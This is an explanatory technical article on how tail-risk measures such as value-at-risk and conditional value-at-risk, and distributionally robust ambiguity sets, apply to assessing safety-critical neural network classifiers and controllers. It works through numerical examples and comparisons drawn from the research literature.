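# Tail risk and distributional robustness in assessing safety-critical neural network classifiers

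## What do accuracy, the median and tail risk measure?

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might classify a camera image as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "clear road", or a medical scan as "tumour" or "no tumour". Its developers adjust many numerical parameters until the program's outputs mostly match a set of labelled examples, rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. A classifier is safety-critical if a wrong classification can injure someone or cause serious damage.

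The usual summary of a classifier's performance is its average accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly, with each input counting equally. Tail risk is how bad the worst outcomes are, which accuracy doesn't measure. A classifier is distributionally robust if its performance stays acceptable under every input distribution in a stated set (the "ambiguity set"), not only under the distribution that the testers sampled. Much of the mathematics of tail risk comes from finance, where an outcome is the money lost on a portfolio. It carries over to classifiers with little adjustment because it requires only a number for how bad each outcome is and a probability distribution over outcomes.

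### From class scores to losses

The network's input is a list of numbers, which for an image are the brightness values of its pixels. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, with the parameters as weights, and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. If the scores for an image are 2.1 for "pedestrian", 1.7 for "cyclist" and −0.5 for "clear road", the decision is "pedestrian".

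The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the classifier gets the input wrong. The margin here is 2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4 if the image shows a pedestrian, and −0.4 if it shows a cyclist. A margin near zero means that a small change in the scores would change the decision.

A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, with higher meaning worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and its mean is the error rate, or one minus the average accuracy. The negative of the margin is another loss. Developers mostly train classifiers on the cross-entropy loss, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. For the scores above, the cross-entropy loss is 0.56 if the image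 shows a pedestrian and 3.16 if the road is clear.

None of these losses reflects the real-world consequences of an error. An assessor can account for consequences by setting the loss for each kind of error according to its severity, for example 1 for mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian and 100 for mistaking a pedestrian for a clear road. Tail measures are computed from the losses, so they can reflect severity only if the losses include it.

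The median loss is the middle value when the losses are sorted, so it describes a typical case. It is nearly useless with 0-or-1 loss, because every classifier that is right more than half the time has a median loss of zero.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Write L for the loss of a randomly drawn outcome, and α for the tail level, the fraction of worst outcomes under consideration. α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

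VaR_α(L) = min { z : P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }

VaR at α = 0.5 is the median, so both are quantiles of the same distribution. Neither measures how large the losses beyond it are. VaR marks where the tail begins, but as Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) point out in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, it does not distinguish between losses slightly worse than the threshold and overwhelming ones.

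Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. One way to write it is as the average of VaR over all tail levels from 0 up to α. The more useful form is the one that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced:

CVaR_α(L) = inf over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊] / α }

Here (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not, and E is the expected value. The minimum equals a tail average, with η marking where the tail starts. Raising η by a small step adds that step to the first term. It also shrinks the excess of every outcome above η by the same step, which lowers the second term by the step times P(L > η)/α. The total therefore falls as η rises while more than a fraction α of outcomes lie above η, and rises once fewer do. It is lowest when exactly a fraction α lies above, which is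 where η equals VaR. At this point E[(L − η)₊]/α is the average amount by which the worst outcomes exceed η, and adding η gives their average loss.

The formula can be used to compute CVaR without first finding VaR. The expression in braces is convex in η, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. With a finite sample, the expectation becomes an average over the test outcomes. Because CVaR is the lowest value the expression can take, any η gives an upper bound on CVaR.

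In the formulas above, α is the size of the tail, as in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024), but notation varies between papers. Finance papers usually state the level as the fraction of outcomes outside the tail, so their "95% CVaR" is a CVaR at α = 0.05 in our notation. Rockafellar and Uryasev use α for the threshold η in their first paper and for the fraction outside the tail in their second.

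### Two systems with the same mean

Suppose system A has a loss of 1 on each of 100 equally likely cases, and system B has a loss of 0 on 99 of them and 100 on the other one.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1 | 1 |
| Median loss | 1 | 0 |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 1 | 20 |

The two systems have the same mean loss. B is better on the median and VaR, and both would stay at zero even if the loss in its one disastrous case rose from 100 to a million. A is better on CVaR by a factor of 20.

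B's CVaR of 20 is the average of its worst five cases, one at 100 and four at 0. In the formula, any η between 0 and 100 gives η + 0.01 × (100 − η)/0.05 = 20 + 0.8η, which is smallest at η = 0. The worst 5% includes only four of the 99 cases tied at B's VaR of zero, so the definition of CVaR has to handle ties correctly. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 100, while averaging all losses at or above VaR includes every case and gives 1, the plain mean. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoid both errors by counting only as much of the tied block as fits in the tail. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, which studies CVaR under another name, note that most definitions agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps. A classifier's test results on a finite set of inputs always have jumps.

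Both measures also depend on the tail level α. B's CVaR rises smoothly as the tail narrows around the bad case, from 10 at α = 0.1 to 20 at α = 0.05 and 100 at α = 0.01. Its VaR is 0 at all three levels but jumps to 100 as soon as α drops below 0.01, so a trivial change in α could determine whether an assessor using VaR passes or fails B.

This does not prove that A is safer, because the two systems have the same total loss over 100 cases. Someone who thinks a loss of 100 is a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1 has no reason to prefer either system and needs only the mean to compare them. CVaR gives extra weight to concentrated harm, and whether that is appropriate depends on what the loss of 100 represents.

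### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". In terms of losses, a system that never loses more than another must not have a higher risk. Adding a fixed loss to every outcome must raise the risk by that amount, and doubling every loss must double the risk. The last property, subadditivity, is that the risk of two losses added together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

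VaR has the first three properties but is not subadditive. Suppose a car has two classifiers, one for pedestrians and one for traffic lights, and each causes a loss of 100 on 4% of journeys, independently of the other. At α = 0.05 each has a VaR of 0, since 4% is less than 5%. But the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the car's VaR is 100. CVaR is subadditive. Each classifier has a CVaR of 80, so the car's CVaR can be at most 160, and it is actually 103.2. An assessor who can only test the parts separately can therefore add their CVaRs to get an upper bound for the whole car, as long as the losses add. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* proves that CVaR is coherent for loss distributions in general, including those with jumps.

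Whether VaR fails depends on the shape of the distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if losses follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, VaR and CVaR both equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. At α = 0.05, the multiple is about 1.64 for VaR and 2.06 for CVaR. Neither measure then adds information beyond the mean and standard deviation. Tail measures are worth computing when losses are lopsided, as B's are.

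### The tail of what?

A tail belongs to a distribution, and work on neural networks uses at least three.

The tail over inputs describes one trained classifier's losses across many single inputs or groups of inputs. Li and colleagues use groups. They pick attributes such as age and race, estimate the average loss at each combination, and take the CVaR of those averages. This equals the highest average loss over any subpopulation that is defined by those attributes and makes up at least a fraction α of the whole. The result can never be higher than the CVaR over single inputs, because averaging within groups smooths out isolated errors.

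When a network controls a system, the natural unit of measurement is the episode, one run of the system from start to finish. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, add up the safety costs within each episode, run each controller for 100 episodes and average the ten highest totals, which gives the CVaR at α = 0.1. In their example, a controller that incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10, well within the limit of 25 that they set for their tasks, but a CVaR of 100. Other work scores an episode by its robustness value, which measures how far the trajectory stays from violating its specification. The tail over inputs does not determine the tail over episodes. A hundred misread frames scattered over a hundred drives may do no harm, while the same hundred in a row on one drive could cause a crash.

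The third distribution is over training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, so a different random seed yields a different network. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments on image classifiers and forecasting models, each run with 100 seeds. The resulting distributions were often far from normal. Mean performance was uncorrelated with stability across runs for image classification and moderately correlated with it for forecasting. The paper also cites work by Pham and colleagues in which differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on individual classes by up to 52.4%.

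The last two numbers are a reason to keep the distributions separate. The tail over runs describes a training recipe, but a developer deploys one network, and can test it and discard it if the run went badly. A recipe may also produce, on every run, a network that is 99% accurate and fails on the same 1% of inputs. The tail over runs would then look excellent even though the tail over inputs had not improved.

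### Between the average and the worst case

At α = 1, the "tail" is the whole distribution and CVaR is the mean. As α shrinks, CVaR rises towards the maximum loss. If there are finitely many outcomes, it equals that maximum once α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome. Tail measures therefore lie between average-case testing and considering only the worst outcome.

Worst-case verification is at the extreme end of this range, though it works differently from the other measures. The analyst chooses a region of inputs and a property, and asks whether any input in the region violates the property. For example, the region might be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small change in each pixel, and the property might be that the margin stays positive. Verification can produce a proof that no violating input exists or find a counterexample, but with large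 networks it often runs out of time before doing either. A proof covers every input in the region, including untested ones, but no inputs outside it.

Verification doesn't use probabilities, so it requires only a region of inputs, but it treats all violations alike, however rare. CVaR requires a distribution of inputs, and if the assumed distribution is wrong then so is the CVaR. Suppose the property to verify is "no loss above 10" and the region contains all the cases of the two systems. A passes and B fails. If B's bad case came up once in a billion cases instead of once in a hundred, its CVaR at α = 0.05 would drop from 20 to 0.000002, but B would still fail verification.

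## Why can good average and median performance hide danger?

A classifier can score well on average and still be dangerous for several reasons, not all of which justify using a tail measure.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. If two classifiers each make 200 errors on 10,000 road images, both are 98% accurate, even if one mistakes 200 cyclists for pedestrians and the other reports a clear road 200 times when someone is standing in it. This is a good reason to weight errors by severity, but not yet a reason to look at tails, because the mean of a severity-weighted loss would also differ between the two classifiers.

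Accuracy also makes large improvements look small near 100%. A rise from 99.9% to 99.99% looks trivial, although it removes nine errors in every ten. Reporting the error rate instead mostly fixes this, but not when a classifier gets every test input right. The error rate is then zero whether the correct class scored highest by a wide margin or a narrow one. To compare how close two such classifiers came to failing, an assessor needs a loss that varies among correct decisions, such as the negative of the margin.

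### Medians and trimmed means

The median doesn't reflect how bad the worse half of the results are. Suppose one controller scores 1,000 on every run, while another scores 1,000 on 51% of runs and fails completely on the other 49%, scoring zero. Both have a median of 1,000. The mean shows the difference in this example, since the second controller's mean is only 510.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a network to choose actions by trial and error, have relied heavily on medians. They score a network by the reward it collects, so the tail is the lowest scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. One game with a huge score can dominate the mean across games, so papers commonly report the median instead. But scores of zero on nearly half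 the games would leave that median unchanged. Some papers reported the highest score that a network reached at any point in training, which reveals even less about the tail.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It falls sharply if an algorithm fails completely on nearly half the games, but it may not fall at all if a fifth of the runs fail completely, because those runs are all in the quarter that it drops. This suits comparisons between algorithms when researchers can do only three to ten runs per game and one freak result could decide the comparison. A safety assessor, however, is looking for the freak results. The interquartile mean is still used, for instance in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which removes the bottom and top 25% of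 run scores before averaging.

In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues also recommend two summaries that keep the bad results. One is a plot of the share of runs that score above each threshold, from which a reader can find any percentile. The other is the "optimality gap", the average amount by which scores fall short of a fixed target, with no credit for exceeding it. This is the same kind of one-sided average as the expected excess in the CVaR formula, except that the analyst fixes the threshold in advance. On the larger Atari benchmark, the optimality gap ranked algorithms differently from the median or interquartile mean. Recent algorithms had mostly improved on the typical game, but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

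Error bars can hide failures too. A confidence interval around the interquartile mean shows how precisely researchers have estimated that mean, and it narrows as they add runs, even if a third of the runs keep failing. The standard deviation measures spread, but it can also miss a cluster of failures. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the results passed a statistical test for normality. On a task that required swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of PPO runs failed with scores near zero, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include them. If 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 1,000, for example, the mean is 700 and the standard deviation is 458, so the band extends down only to 242.

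Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead, as a share of the possible range of scores. This would reveal the failed pendulum runs, but it would miss a failure that occurred in only 4% of runs. They accept this limitation so that a single run can't distort the result. They found a range of at most 5% in ordinary classification, so variation between training runs is a milder problem for classifiers than for controllers.

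CVaR averages the worst results, which the median and the interquartile mean ignore. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting it for the final scores of many training runs and for repeated episodes of one trained network. They also applied it to sudden drops in performance during training and to the fall from the best performance so far. They compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on 60 Atari games, and found that the best algorithms by median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses one of their measures, applying CVaR to repeated episodes of each trained network.

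A percentile from the bad end of the distribution can miss danger that CVaR reveals. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared the costs of an expert controller and a network that had learned to imitate it, with lower costs being better. On a simulated walking task at α = 0.1, VaR was about −5,403 for the expert and −5,314 for the imitator, slightly favoring the expert. CVaR was −2,311 for the expert and −3,359 for the imitator, strongly favoring the imitator. The expert's worst tenth of episodes began at a slightly lower cost but had a much higher average cost. This shows that the two measures can disagree, but each CVaR averages only five of a controller's 50 episodes, too few to establish which controller is safer.

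### A digit classifier on six input distributions

The clearest numerical example for classifiers accompanies a verification theorem in Kishida (2025), *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*. It uses a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units, which classifies 8 × 8 greyscale images of handwritten digits with 98% test accuracy.

Kishida took the mean and covariance of the images of the digit "6" and generated synthetic inputs from six distributions that share them but differ in shape. The uniform distribution has no extreme values, the normal has few, and Student's t has many. For each input, Kishida computed the margin, with "6" as the correct class. The last column below is the average margin over the worst 20% of inputs. The table shows margins, not losses, so higher is better.

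| Input distribution | Mean margin | Median margin | Share correct | Tail margin (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 8.178 | 100% | 6.450 |
| Power law | 7.637 | 8.364 | 97.3% | 3.941 |
| Lognormal | 7.424 | 7.923 | 98.6% | 3.869 |
| Weibull | 7.324 | 7.774 | 98.5% | 3.834 |
| Normal | 7.116 | 7.210 | 100% | 4.280 |
| Student's t | 5.841 | 6.803 | 94.3% | −0.092 |

The power law ranks first by median margin but third by tail margin, while the normal distribution ranks fifth by median margin and second by tail margin. Student's t has a median of 6.803, not far below the normal's 7.210, but its tail margin is negative. An assessor who saw only the medians would think the network performs about equally well under Student's t and the normal distribution.

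Kishida argues that the tail margin is the decisive column because the share correct saturates. This is true of the uniform and normal distributions, where the share correct is 100% for both and only the tail margins (6.450 for uniform, 4.280 for normal) show that the network has more room to spare on uniform inputs. It's much less true of the rest of the table. The share correct already ranks Student's t last and the normal distribution above the power law, while the mean and median margins both wrongly rank the power law above the normal. The example is therefore stronger evidence against relying on the mean and median margins than against relying on accuracy.

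The mean margin lets very large margins on easy inputs compensate for negative margins on others, even though a margin of 12 is no safer in practice than a margin of 8 if both decisions are correct. Averaging exposes this problem, but the cause is using the margin as a measure of benefit.

For Student's t, the tail margin does add information beyond accuracy. The network misclassifies only 5.7% of those inputs, so the worst 20% also includes 14.3% that it gets right. The average margin over that 20% is still negative, so the negative margins must be, on average, more than 2.5 times as large as the positive ones. The network is therefore wrong more often on these inputs and also wrong by a wide margin.

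The table is limited evidence. Every synthetic input counts as a "6" by construction, but some extreme draws from a heavy-tailed distribution may not look like a "6" to anyone. The table also covers only one digit and one small network, so it shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do for classifiers in use.

### When CVaR only repeats the error rate

With 0-or-1 loss, CVaR contains no information that the error rate lacks. Let p be the error rate and sort the inputs from worst to best. A fraction p of them have a loss of 1 and all the others have a loss of 0. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of errors and its average loss is 1. If p is smaller than α, errors fill a share p/α of the tail and correct decisions fill the rest, so the average is p/α. In both cases:

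CVaR_α = min(1, p/α)

The minimisation formula for CVaR gives the same result. For η between 0 and 1, the expression in braces is η + (1 − η)p/α. This is linear in η, going from p/α at η = 0 to 1 at η = 1, so its minimum is the smaller of p/α and 1.

Every classifier with a 2% error rate therefore has a CVaR of 40% at α = 0.05. This is just the error rate multiplied by 20, so it is less alarming than it sounds. When the error rate exceeds 5%, CVaR is less informative than accuracy, since classifiers with error rates of 6% and 30% both have a CVaR of 100%.

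*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves this result for deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input, and shows that randomised ones can do better. Suppose a system picks one of ten networks at random for each decision. Each network is wrong on 2% of inputs, and no two are wrong on the same input. Errors are then possible on 20% of inputs, each with a one-in-ten chance, so the expected loss in the worst 5% is 10%, compared with 40% for a single network. The average error rate is still 2%. The improvement comes from measuring each input's loss as its probability of error, and it doesn't help someone harmed by a single wrong decision.

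Even when errors are weighted by severity, CVaR can rank classifiers the same way as mean loss. Suppose correct decisions have zero loss and errors have positive losses of any size. If the error rate is at most α, all the errors fall within the worst α fraction of cases and the rest of that fraction has zero loss, so CVaR is the mean loss divided by α. For a classifier with 98% accuracy, CVaR at α = 0.05 is therefore 20 times the mean severity-weighted loss.

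An assessor learns something new from a tail over single inputs only if the tail is narrower than the error rate, so that it holds the severe errors and leaves out mild ones, or if the loss also varies among correct decisions, as Kishida's margins do. The assessor can instead measure the tail over groups of inputs, but this requires attributes that divide the inputs into groups.

### Training against the worst reweighting

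The same limit undermines a seemingly natural way to make classifiers robust. In distributionally robust training, the developer minimises the loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set instead of under the training distribution. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, examined ambiguity sets that contain every distribution within a fixed "f-divergence" of the training distribution. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions using the ratio of the probabilities they give to each input. In effect, an adversary reweights the training examples to make the average loss as high as the fixed divergence allows. CVaR corresponds to an adversary who can multiply the weight of any example by at most 1/α.

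Their first theorem concerns the right-or-wrong loss. As long as the worst-case error is below 100%, one classifier has a lower worst-case error than another if and only if it has a lower ordinary error. This is because the adversary can only move weight from correct decisions to errors. All errors have the same loss, so the worst-case error depends only on how many errors there were to begin with.

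Developers train on graded losses such as cross-entropy, but this does not necessarily avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues show that, for classifiers with two classes, a solution of the robust training problem also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss that is more sensitive to outliers. The resulting classifier may be robust as measured by cross-entropy but not in its actual decisions. In their experiments with linear classifiers, robust training gave a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight datasets, though on one the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. By the first theorem, the worst-case error was then higher too.

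Their remedy is to restrict the adversary. The developer divides the data into groups, for example by class or by the place where someone collected them, and the adversary may change how common each group is but not the mix of inputs within it. For one standard divergence, and if the permitted shift δ is not too large, the worst-case error becomes

R + √δ × S

where R is the ordinary error rate and S is the standard deviation of the error rates across groups, with each group weighted by its size. Take two classifiers that both have a 2% error rate. One makes errors at that rate in every group. The other has a 20% error rate in a group that makes up a tenth of the data and makes no errors elsewhere. At δ = 0.5 the first still has a worst-case error of 2%. For the second, S is 6%, so the worst-case error is about 6.2%. The adversary gets there by raising the weak group's share of the data from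 10% to about 31%.

Training with this restriction worked better on some datasets, but it usually raised the ordinary error. For shifts in how common each class is, it reduced the worst-case error on a dataset of letters from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. On a dataset of satellite images, it raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% without changing the worst-case error. The developer chooses the groups, and the guarantee doesn't cover a weak subgroup within one of them.

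### Confident errors

Another way to get a graded loss is to measure how confident the classifier was when it made a mistake. *Fragility-aware Classification for Understanding Risk and Improving Generalization* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Fragility Index, which is based on this idea. The index is easiest to understand for a two-class classifier that outputs the probability that an input is positive, for example that a patient has a disease.

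For a pair of one positive and one negative case, the "ranking error" ε is the probability of being positive that the classifier gives the negative case minus the probability it gives the positive one. It should be well below zero, and a large positive value means that the classifier confidently ranked the two the wrong way round. AUC, a common performance measure, is the share of such pairs that the classifier ranks correctly, so it does not measure the size of ε.

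The Fragility Index is the smallest number k ≥ 0 for which the average ranking error stays below a target τ plus k times the distance between the data and any shifted version of the data. A low index means that the average ranking error grows slowly as the distribution moves away from the one tested. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard f-divergence, then k is the solution of

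k × ln E[exp(ε/k)] = τ

The exponential makes large positive errors count far more than small ones. The index also sets an upper limit of exp(−(θ − τ)/k) on the share of pairs with an error of θ or more.

In one example of the Fragility Index, two classifiers, called C and D here, assess four patients, two with the disease and two without. Both classifiers give the sick patients probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. C gives the healthy patients 0.2 and 0.7, while D gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Each classifies three of the four patients correctly and ranks three of the four pairs of sick and healthy patients correctly, so both have an accuracy and AUC of 0.75. At τ = 0, the Fragility Index is 0.073 for C and 0.163 for D, because D was more confident about the healthy patient it got wrong. In a second example on simulated data, two models with an AUC of about 0.904 had indices of 0.125 and 0.211.

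Whether a classifier's confidence matters depends on how its output is used. If doctors review only the uncertain cases, they will miss a high-confidence error but may catch a low-confidence one. Yang and colleagues simulated a workflow of this kind and report lower costs from classifiers trained on their index. If a machine acts on the chosen class alone, the classifier's confidence in an error doesn't change the consequences.

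A developer can also change every confidence, and therefore the index, without changing any decision, by dividing all the class scores by the same constant before converting them to probabilities. This division changes raw margins too, so comparing the tail margins of two different networks is risky. Kishida's table avoids this problem because the same network produced every row.

### Is expected cost enough?

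One could object that tail measures are unnecessary. Accuracy treats a lethal error like a harmless one, but giving each error a loss that reflects its severity and then taking the mean would seem to fix that. On this view, a tail measure counts severity twice, once in the loss and again by singling out the tail.

Yang and colleagues reject the mean because it is risk-neutral and doesn't penalise rare disasters enough. Their own example doesn't support them very well. The mean ranking error is −0.3 for both C and D, but only because confident correct rankings count as negative errors and cancel out the confident mistake. If correct rankings count as zero, the mean is 0.025 for C and 0.05 for D. Mean cross-entropy is also lower for C, at 0.51 against 0.58. In this example, averaging a sensible loss is enough to identify D as the worse classifier.

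A harder test is a case where expected cost and CVaR disagree. In this hypothetical example, the severities are still 1 for mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian and 100 for missing a pedestrian, and two classifiers, E and F, produce the following results on 10,000 images.

| | Classifier E | Classifier F |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists mistaken for pedestrians | 500 | 198 |
| Pedestrians missed | 0 | 2 |
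| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Mean loss | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| CVaR at α = 0.001 | 1.0 | 20.8 |

F is better than E on accuracy, expected cost, and CVaR at α = 0.05. For both classifiers, CVaR at that level is the mean cost multiplied by 20. E is better when the tail is narrower than the worst 398 images, or about 4%, and much better when the tail is only the worst ten.

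If the severities are right, the objection succeeds. F causes less harm in total, and an assessor who still prefers E must believe that missing a pedestrian is more than 151 times as bad as mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian, because at that ratio the two expected losses are equal. It would be more honest to state that belief and change the loss than to leave it at 100 and use CVaR to correct it without saying so. CVaR also doesn't help someone who thinks that no number of minor errors could outweigh a death, because it still adds up losses and trades them off, only within a smaller set of outcomes.

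But expected harm depends on how common each kind of image is, as well as on how severe each error is. F has the lower expected harm in the test, where it missed two pedestrians in 10,000 images. If the scenes that cause F to miss pedestrians are just 1.6 times as common on real roads as in the test, and nothing else changes, F becomes the more harmful classifier. Two misses are far too few to rule that out.

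CVaR is justified as a precaution when the test set may contain too few of the bad cases. On a test set, it is the highest expected cost that can result from reweighting the cases, if no case may count for more than 1/α times its original share. *Boosted CVaR Classification* uses this reweighting in its proof. An assessor who is sure of the frequencies does not need CVaR, but one who suspects that the worst cases could be up to 20 times as common in use has a reason to compute it at α = 0.05. If the suspicion concerns one particular kind of scene, it is more informative to raise the frequency of that scene alone and recalculate the mean.

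Reweighting the test cases helps only with dangers that are in the test set and were assigned the correct loss. It cannot add a dangerous scene that the testers never sampled, and if they recorded a lethal error as harmless, its loss stays zero under any weighting.

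## How badly can a classifier do when the mix of inputs changes?

Distributional robustness extends the idea of reweighting test cases. An assessor chooses an ambiguity set 𝒬 and computes the highest average loss under any distribution in it:

worst-case loss = sup over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L]

The assessor does not have to predict which of these distributions the classifier will face. But the number does not cover distributions outside the set, so it is useful only if the set includes the distributions that actually occur.

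### What each kind of set covers

| Ambiguity set | What it contains | A change it covers | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named groups | Every mixture of the listed groups | A hospital admits more elderly patients | A weak subgroup that nobody listed becomes more common |
| Subpopulations of size at least α | Every part of the tested population that chosen attributes can pick out and that makes up at least a fraction α of it | Elderly outpatients become the main users, though nobody listed them as a group | A group smaller than α takes over, or one that the attributes do not record |
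| f-divergence ball | Every reweighting of the tested inputs up to a fixed total change | Night driving becomes somewhat more common | Snow falls, and no test image shows snow |
| Wasserstein ball | Every distribution that results from moving inputs a limited average distance | Sensor noise slightly alters every image | A new kind of object appears, unlike anything in the test |
| Fixed mean and covariance | Every distribution with that mean and covariance | Extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve would suggest | A dirty lens darkens every image, which shifts the mean |

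A classifier's average loss on a mixture of named groups is a weighted average of its losses on the individual groups. No mixture can therefore be worse than the worst group, so the assessor only has to measure each group separately.

The last three rows are the standard families in the mathematical literature, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still uses them as its examples. An f-divergence ball is the kind of set that Hu and colleagues examined, and its radius ρ is the largest divergence it allows. For the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared relative change in probability, Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the worst-case loss as

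inf over η of { η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √E[(L − η)₊²] }

This is like the formula for CVaR, but it squares the excess over η before averaging, so the largest losses count for more. The 1/α cap on reweighting that gives CVaR is a limiting case of these balls.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes that if a ball is defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence or some others, an input with zero probability in the tested distribution has zero probability throughout the ball. A finite test set gives zero probability to every image outside it. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around the test set therefore can't contain the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, however large the radius.

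A Wasserstein ball is the set of distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance, the radius, of the test distribution, and it can include distributions with inputs that were never tested. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. With a radius of 0.1, an adversary could move every input by 0.1 or a tenth of the inputs by 1. At radius zero, the worst-case average loss is the average loss on the test set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that it becomes the loss on the worst possible input once the radius is at least the largest distance between any two possible inputs. Duchi and Namkoong accept that reaching untested inputs is an advantage, but say that Wasserstein problems remain hard to compute outside restrictive cases. The distance between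 inputs also has to reflect the changes that matter. For example, shifting a photograph a few pixels sideways changes almost every pixel value, so a pixel-by-pixel distance can be large even though a person would hardly notice the shift.

Moment sets need only a mean and a covariance, and Kishida's six digit distributions all belong to the same set. But the mean and covariance have to be estimated. According to *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020), sparse, high-dimensional data on rare events do not yield reliable estimates, so moment sets cannot be used for such problems.

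### Why the worst subpopulation is a tail average

Let Z be the attributes that define subpopulations, such as age and scanner type. The conditional risk μ(Z) is the average loss among inputs with a given value of Z. For the 0-or-1 loss, μ(Z) is the error rate among those inputs.

Suppose a subpopulation with distribution Q makes up a fraction a ≥ α of the whole population P. The remainder has some distribution Q′, so P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′. The second term can't be negative, so Q gives each value of Z at most 1/a ≤ 1/α times its probability under P. Conversely, any Q within the 1/α limit is a subpopulation of size α, because P − αQ is non-negative and can serve as the remainder. Choosing a subpopulation therefore means choosing weights w(Z) between 0 and 1/α that average 1 under P. The subpopulation's average loss is E[w(Z)μ(Z)].

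For any number η,

E[wμ] = η + E[w(μ − η)] ≤ η + E[(μ − η)₊]/α

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality holds because replacing the negative values of μ − η with zero and then raising every weight to its maximum cannot lower the average. The right-hand side is the expression that is minimised over η to get CVaR, with μ in place of the loss. Since the bound holds for every η, no subpopulation can have an average loss above the CVaR of μ.

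A subpopulation reaches the bound if it gives the maximum weight to the values of Z with the highest conditional risk, until these make up a fraction α of the population, and no weight to the others. If values tie at the cutoff, it may include only part of one. Setting η to the VaR of μ(Z) then makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so the worst average loss over subpopulations of size at least α is exactly CVaR_α(μ(Z)).

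Take a classifier with a 1% error rate on 95% of inputs and a 21% error rate on the other 5%, where Z records which group an input belongs to. Its average error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. The worst twentieth of the population is the weak group, with 21% errors. A larger subpopulation has to include some of the strong group:

| Smallest subpopulation considered (α) | Worst average error rate |
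|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 21% |

CVaR over single inputs would be 40% at α = 0.05, as for any classifier with a 2% error rate. That figure applies to a subpopulation selected by looking at which decisions were wrong, whereas the 21% applies to a group that an assessor could identify beforehand.

An assessor who can't settle on a value of α can start from the highest acceptable loss instead. Li and colleagues define α* as the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable, and propose it as a certificate of robustness. If the limit is a 5% error rate, α* is 25% here, so every subpopulation containing at least a quarter of the population meets the limit. A smaller α* is better because the guarantee then covers smaller groups.

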